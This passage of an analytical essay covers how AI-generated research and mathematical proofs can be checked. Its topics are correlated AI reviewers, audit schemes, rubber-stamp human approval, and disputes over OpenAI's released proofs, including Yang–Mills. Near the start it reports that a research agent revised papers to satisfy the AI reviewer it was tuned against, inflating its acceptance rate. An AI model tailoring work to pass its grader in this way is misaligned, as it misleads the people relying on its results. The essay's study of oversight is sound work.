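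But a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well on two bad papers. The test is slight evidence that this reviewer passes a low share of false claims (f in the earlier calculation), and no evidence about the share of true claims it passes (s).

The AI reviewer that ScientistTwo used while preparing its papers accepted 92% of them. A second AI reviewer, which the developers had kept out of the process, accepted 72%. The second reviewer may simply be stricter, but the 72% figure is safer to use because the system had not revised its papers to satisfy that reviewer.

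Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might expect. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a finding that nine AI judges made such similar mistakes that they were worth about two independent votes. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ between their errors, a standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If nine judges are equivalent to only two independent ones, the correlation between their errors, ρ, is about 0.44. As the number of judges grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.3 independent ones. A field would therefore gain more from adding one reviewer that makes different mistakes than from adding more of the same judges.

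The mistakes AI reviewers miss tend to be the same ones that undermined the agents' papers. In studies summarised by Gusev and Bernal Neira, automated checkers caught nearly all planted execution failures when given the program's logs, but fewer mismatches between a paper and its code. Agents reviewing 72 student projects reliably found technical problems but missed problems of interpretation. These results come from particular models, and the studies will need repeating as models improve.

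### Claims fixed in advance and audits afterwards

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, propose a way to check AI-produced results in bulk while leaving certain decisions to people:

1. A person states the claims and what would count as confirming them, and nobody may change the list while the checks run.
2. Several tools check each claim, each starting from the original wording, and the person reviews how they interpreted anything ambiguous.
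3. An audit compares what each tool checked with what the claim says. For each mismatch, the person decides whether to retry, accept the result with a label, amend the claim openly or stop.
4. The person accepts or rejects the final verdicts.

In a small trial, one claim was that the maximum of xe^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, about 0.3679. The system split the claim in two, disproving that the maximum is exactly 0.37 and proving that it rounds to 0.37. A person would then have to say which version the author meant.

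To save time, people would concentrate on claims that the system had flagged, for example because the tools disagreed. This could have caught the overstatement in the rejected paper, since a test of six signals doesn't match a claim about all possible signals. It would help less with the hand-picked traits in the other paper, because the tools check whether a calculation matches the plan, not whether the plan was sensible. If the agent has already finished its study, the list of claims comes from the published paper, so settling the list at that point cannot undo selective reporting.

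Eigner and colleagues raise a further objection themselves, that a claim will appear correct if every tool misreads it in the same way. In the survey example, two statistics packages could both treat 9 as a rating and agree on 3.6 to six decimal places. In their system, one AI model writes the instructions for all the tools, so a shared misreading is a real possibility. They have tried the first part of the system on two claims and have not measured how many errors it catches.

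Gusev and Bernal Neira propose reducing the human role as evidence supports it. Experts would check a random sample of the claims that agents had accepted and publish the error rate. A field would let agents take over judging a given kind of result once these audits showed that agents judged it at least as well as people do, and would return the task to people if a later audit showed otherwise. The audits would use the field's own results and be repeated whenever the models changed.

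Random sampling partly addresses the problem of shared misreadings. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong and the tools flag 100 claims, including 40 of the wrong ones. People who read only the flagged claims will miss the other ten. If an expert also checks 100 of the 900 unflagged claims at random, she has about a 69% chance of checking at least one of those ten. But she has to go back to the original question and data, or she may repeat the misreading.

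Showing that agents are no worse than people is much harder. If both misjudge 10% of claims, an auditor would need about 450 claims judged by people and another 450 judged by agents to have an 80% chance of showing that agents are at most five percentage points worse. Someone would also have to establish the right answer for each claim. Gusev and Bernal Neira assume three days per study for reviewing their own agents' output. At that rate, 900 studies would take one person more than ten years. Having people and agents judge the same claims would reduce the number needed, but the model might still be obsolete before the audit ended. For judgements of importance, Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest comparing verdicts with later outcomes, such as whether others used the result, which would take even longer.

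Detecting a bad reviewer takes far fewer checks than showing that one is reliable, as with the A-Lab's most common error. The proposal is therefore practical for narrow claims that experts can settle quickly, such as whether a paper used the statistical test it describes. For whole studies like those Kirgis and colleagues examined, a field could use small audits to decide when to take work back from agents, but it would rarely have enough evidence to assign them the work in the first place.

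The two proposals also differ on why people are needed. Eigner and colleagues argue that no program can always tell whether a check matches what the author meant, so a person has to decide. Gusev and Bernal Neira reply in effect that people misjudge claims too, and that programs should be compared with actual human reviewers. As a general argument, theirs is stronger. But the person who asked the original question knows things about its meaning that the tools may not, and writing them down before the agent starts takes little effort. A field could have her do that and still audit a random sample of the unflagged claims.

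### Approval without checking

Both proposals assume that people who are supposed to check a result will do so. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) asked users of CoSLR, an AI system for writing literature reviews, about this. CoSLR helps find papers, summarises them and drafts a report, and at three points it stops until the user approves its work.

After using the system for about fifteen minutes, 63 people rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports without further human checking, on a scale from 1 to 5 (highest). Of these, 22 (35%) answered 4 or 5, 22 answered 3, and 19 answered 1 or 2. Among self-described researchers, 30% answered 4 or 5, compared with 43% of the others, but the sample was too small to show a real difference between the groups.

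Islam and colleagues asked people whether they trusted a summary but did not observe whether they would put it in a paper unread. Most participants were students and researchers in software engineering, recruited by convenience, and none completed a full review. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how often researchers skip checks. It does show that some people are willing to trust this kind of work unchecked after very little experience with it, even when the software tells them to review it.

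Requiring a human to approve every AI-written study may achieve little. If a third of reviewers approved studies without reading them, and the rest caught a third of the serious errors, as in the better results from trials of peer review, reviewers would catch only about 22% of serious errors overall. Every study would still be recorded as approved by a human, and readers might trust the studies more than they would have without the requirement.

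Islam and colleagues suggest making approval take more effort where a mistake would do the most harm, for example by having the user open a cited source and confirm that it supports the claim. Earlier research they cite found that such measures reduce overreliance on AI, but that people find them less useful. An editor could also plant a few known errors among the studies and count how many each reviewer catches. This would measure the human reviewers' error rate, which a field would need to know anyway before it could say that agents were no worse.

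## Who answers for a result that no one understands

A reviewer who approves a study without reading it gives readers someone to blame if the study is wrong, but no better reason to believe it. The Riemann proof of November 2026 created nearly the opposite situation, in which mathematicians had excellent reasons to believe the theorem but nobody could have defended the argument step by step. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which a group of mathematicians had issued in June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, dealt with this kind of problem. IMA's announcement of it, *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, raised the question of who is responsible for errors when a proof comes from a company's AI model that academics can't use.

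### Rules for papers that nobody understands yet

After its Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They and the company agreed that the mathematicians would instead form an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers, Ravi Vakil and Edward Witten, are unpaid and have no power over any company. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) concedes that the companies may ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity. But he thinks mathematicians could hardly complain about how companies release results if they refused to say how to do it better.

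AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received over 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). A "clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations, but that could be less than half, and the people who chose to answer were probably not typical of the whole profession.

AGMAI starts from a traditional norm, that the authors of a paper understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated paper, she should follow the usual practice of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. If nobody understands the paper yet, AGMAI wants the AI company to do several things:

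- Put the paper in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, and that gives it a permanent identifier and records later changes.
- Publish the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost.
- Formalise the proof as far as possible and supply a challenge file for comparator. If this would take too long, state how much of the proof has a formal version.
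- Explain how it chose the problem. If it releases many results at once, it should also give the number of comparably difficult problems that its models tried and failed to solve.
- Search the literature for earlier work to cite, and have a model rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper.

A company can do most of this without understanding the proof. The number of failures is especially useful for results without a formal proof. Suppose that a company's models produce a plausible proof for every problem, whether or not the proof is correct, and its reviewers approve one in every hundred bad proofs. If the models try 25 problems and solve 20, the company will release 20 good proofs and, on average, 0.05 bad ones. If they try 2,000 problems and solve 20, it will release 20 good proofs and about 20 bad ones. A reader who saw only the papers could not tell which of these had happened.

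AGMAI also proposes that companies pay for the work of understanding what they release, with existing nonprofit institutions deciding who gets the money. Under these rules, nobody has to be able to defend the argument when it appears, but the company must make sure that people come to understand it later. This is a large departure from the traditional norm.

AGMAI first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. A week later, OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts in its own GitHub repository. Such a model had produced them. *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* in The Indian Express reports that the Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of disregarding the group's central request and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The association's members pledge not to work with any commercial AI company.

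### The Fields medallists and the Harvard summit

Twenty-five Fields Medal winners had made a more basic objection on 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. Tao (2026) published their declaration on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, regretting that there had been no time to consult more widely. Nearly 8,000 people had endorsed the declaration by 22 September.

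Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that the medallists describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also think AI-conceived ideas will never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians are willing to develop them and fit them into the rest of the subject. A formal proof does not answer these complaints, because they are not about whether the results are true. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* quotes the medallists' view that the processes that lead to understanding "invariably take time and are based on human interaction".

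On 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss changes to the profession. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they recommend that formal proof supplement existing mathematical practice, with subject experts guiding how reusable libraries are built. They also want departments to place less value on being first to prove a result, especially if an AI system could have produced the argument with little work. They say that turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics should count as an important contribution.

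The Harvard participants suggest that large groups of authors could list what each person did, as laboratory scientists do. Where the roles are not clear, the authors should together understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims. The participants write that "neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this responsibility."

AGMAI would let a company release a paper before anyone understands it, while the Harvard participants expect a paper's authors to answer for it however thoroughly programs have checked it. The two positions are compatible if a company's release isn't treated as an ordinary authored paper, and the Harvard participants welcome repositories for AI-generated results. Alpöge met neither standard. He put his name to his proof but said that he had not mastered all of the mathematics around it, so he fell short of the Harvard standard for authors even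 though the proof passed every reported check. He fell short of AGMAI's standard because he did not name the version of Claude or say how many attempts had failed.

The groups also disagree about working with AI companies. The Harvard participants want sustained partnerships with industry, while AGMAI would prefer companies to keep their private models away from advanced problems. The medallists call for urgent discussion among mathematicians, companies and society, but the passages newspapers quoted give no procedure for releasing a result.

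### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI's next large claim, on 26 October, was a difficult test for these rules. Yang–Mills theory is the framework physicists use to describe electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. Its predictions match experiments extremely well, but nobody had proved that the quantum version exists as a mathematical object in four dimensions. Proving this is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The other half is proving that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

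OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved existence. Peter Woit, who writes a blog on mathematics and physics at Columbia University, quotes the announcement in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). The model produced a written proof on 9 September, and OpenAI finished a Lean version on 16 October. The company then gave the 1,147-page manuscript to the physicists David Gross, Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, and left its release to them.

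According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI will not seek academic credit for such results. Experts who explain the results will get credit for their explanations and are responsible for ensuring that the results acknowledge earlier work. This arrangement does not establish who would answer for a mistake in the proof.

Hindustan Times reported that the committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. AGMAI called for immediate release. The committee later explained that OpenAI had brought it an important claim it had not expected or asked for, and that it felt responsible for checking the claim before distributing it. It compared this with the checks moderators make before a paper appears on a preprint server. A reader of Woit's blog objected that moderators don't publish titles and abstracts while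 holding back the papers.

For the first two weeks, outsiders had only OpenAI's word for the result. The company had released large Lean proofs before, so they could reasonably believe that Lean had accepted another one, but they could not tell exactly what theorem OpenAI had proved. Woit at first wondered whether the result covered only a small volume of space, which would have been a much weaker theorem. OpenAI could have made the claim clear on the first day by publishing the formal statement and its definitions, even if the committee needed more time with the manuscript.

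On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists had checked that the Lean formalisation matched the problem, and that they published the roughly one million lines of code. They wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the manuscript. According to Woit (2026), *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, they had also released the manuscript by 26 November, citing "a good deal of controversy" over their decision to withhold it. Outsiders can now run the code and read the manuscript.

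### What "existence" means

The main dispute since then has been over the theorem's content. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit (2026) argues that OpenAI has not solved even half of the prize problem. He quotes the official description by Jaffe and Witten, which excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution unless other techniques establish properties of the limit.

Mathematicians usually reach the limit by starting with a version of the theory on a grid of points in a finite box, where every quantity is well defined, and then making the grid finer and the box larger. A compactness argument shows that the relevant quantities stay within bounds, so they must approach a limit along some sequence of ever finer grids. The argument need not show what the limit is like or that there is only one. For example, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … stays within bounds, but taking every other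 term gives a limit of 1 or −1, depending on where one starts.

Woit thinks OpenAI has proved existence only in this weak sense. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that the accompanying paper acknowledges that it proves neither a mass gap nor the uniqueness of the infinite-volume limit. Witten, who helped write the official description, called the proof a "very important milestone" in an Economist article carried by Mint. His opinion is good evidence that the theorem matters, but it doesn't settle whether the exclusion applies. Jaffe, who wrote the description with him, sits on the committee that was satisfied.

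Even satisfying a list of standard axioms would not be enough to identify the limit as Yang–Mills theory. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) proved in Lean that a free quantum field theory in four dimensions satisfies one such list, the Glimm–Jaffe axioms. Particles in a free theory don't interact, so it is not Yang–Mills theory. A reader of Woit's blog warned that someone could construct a free theory in a complicated way and mistake it for Yang–Mills theory. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, whose statement of the problem is separate from OpenAI's, acknowledges that a two-dimensional toy model satisfies its version of the existence requirement.

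Lean's kernel can't determine whether the definitions in a proof match the physics, so specialists have to judge that. Woit doubts that the committee is well suited to this, because he considers Jaffe its only expert on rigorous constructions. Douglas's formalisation is some evidence against Woit's doubt, since the committee's main task was to compare Lean definitions with physics.

Outsiders have less reason to accept the other theories in the announcement. OpenAI also claimed to have proved that quantum chromodynamics (the theory of the strong force) and "a unified completion of the Standard Model" exist. Woit describes the committee's assessments of both as highly incomplete. He also points out that the supposed completion has no Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model.

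### Whether a machine can testify

The committee vouched for a theorem whose written proof it did not fully understand. Philosophers of testimony disagree about what such vouching adds. On assurance views, a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and this is part of the hearer's reason to believe it. Richard Moran defended such a view in "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005). The hearer can blame the speaker if the claim turns out to be false, but it makes no sense to blame a photograph, even though a photograph may be better evidence than anybody's word. On reliability views, the hearer's justification depends only on how reliable the source's statements are.

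An AI model's output can read like an assurance, such as "this completes the proof". But the model does not lose its reputation or its job if the proof is wrong, and nobody knows how to hold it to a promise. If testimony requires a speaker who can take responsibility, current models do not testify, and their outputs are evidence in the same way as an instrument's readings. A theorist who judges testimony by the reliability of its source can count a machine as a source of testimony, and would then want to know its error rate.

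Jennifer Lackey has a well-known example that favours reliability. A schoolteacher rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because it is on the syllabus. Her pupils seem to learn the facts from her even though she doesn't believe them. So a source can apparently pass on knowledge without having it, or even believing what it passes on. A defender of assurance can point out that biologists do have the evidence and that the school answers for the lessons. Hardwig's chain of authority is therefore intact in this case, but it may not be for a machine-generated proof.

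Eavesdroppers are a harder case for assurance views. Suppose a mathematician tells her colleague that a lemma is false, and a student at the next table overhears. She has promised the student nothing, but he has about as much reason as her colleague to believe her. The assurance affects who may complain if she was wrong much more than it affects whether the lemma is false.

A company can vouch for some things without understanding them. The head of a drug company can guarantee that its tablets are pure without being able to do the chemistry, because the company tests every batch and accepts the blame if it skips a test. OpenAI could likewise vouch that it used certain prompts, that a kernel accepted a certain file, and that its models failed on a certain number of problems. AGMAI's demands are mostly for statements like these.

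An author who vouches for an argument normally has to be able to answer questions about it. A reviewer's question exposed the gap in Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Wiles and Taylor could repair it because they understood the rest. If nobody at a company understands a proof, the company can put a reviewer's question to its model and may get a good answer. But unless someone can judge that answer, the company is only relaying the model's output, as it did with the proof.

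The committee avoided this difficulty by limiting what it vouched for. Its members' reputations are almost no evidence that the million lines of Lean are free of invalid steps, since a kernel checks that far better than they can. Their word matters more on whether the formal statement matches the physics, because the evidence for that is largely the judgement of people who know the subject.

### Understanding as part of acceptance

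The medallists' view of what mathematics is for has a precedent in "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), an essay by William Thurston, himself a Fields medallist. Thurston was replying to an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn that called for a clearer separation between proved and speculative mathematics. According to Collas's *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems. He thought that the controversy over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its truth, and that people wanted to understand why it was true.

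In the 1970s Thurston rapidly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. The theorems were correct, but he wrote them up in a style that outsiders found hard to learn from, and mathematicians began advising each other to stay out of the subject because he was finishing it off. Many of them left. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much of his effort into teaching people how he thought about them. This is a single case, and Thurston was judging his own influence, but it suggests that a rapid series of correct results can damage a field even when a person produces them.

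Tao's account of acceptance, in which the community digests a proof after someone has explained it, fits this history. Digestion gives mathematicians methods they can use on other problems. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney contrasts two of Alpöge's earlier results, according to the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos, summarising a Guardian report. In July, after a weekend's work with AI, Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. It showed that mathematicians had been approaching the problem the wrong way, and they understood the counterexample quickly. The second result, a month later, was huge progress on Hadamard matrices, with no indication of how it had been achieved. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, says in the same article that the AI proofs she has examined "bury the ideas themselves".

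Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he doesn't think the medallists' objections will hold up over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that standards of understanding and proof have always changed. His best example is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its proof was written over decades and runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, yet group theorists routinely rely on it.

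The comparison is imperfect, because people wrote each part of that proof and could explain it. But their understanding of the parts did not guarantee that the proof was complete. Specialists announced the classification in the early 1980s, but one large case turned out to have a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled in 2004 with about 1,200 pages.

A field can also aim for understanding without requiring it for knowledge. Doctors had known for some seventy years that aspirin relieved pain when John Vane explained how it worked in 1971. They wanted the explanation, and it led to new drugs, but they were not wrong to prescribe aspirin in the meantime. Thurston himself assumes this distinction when he says that people knew the four-colour theorem was true before they understood why.

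Much of the case for requiring understanding was that it helped catch errors. Thurston observed that mathematics was reliable mainly because people thought critically about ideas, and only secondarily because they checked formal arguments. At the time, a field would usually have been reckless to accept a long proof that nobody understood. Proof-checking kernels can now verify formal proofs that nobody understands, but not the hundreds of results that OpenAI released without a formal proof.

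Mathematicians still have to understand a theorem's statement before they can use it. Number theorists already knew exactly what the Riemann hypothesis was. But anyone who wants to build on the existence of Yang–Mills theory first has to find out which properties the limit has been shown to have, and specialists were still arguing about that in November.
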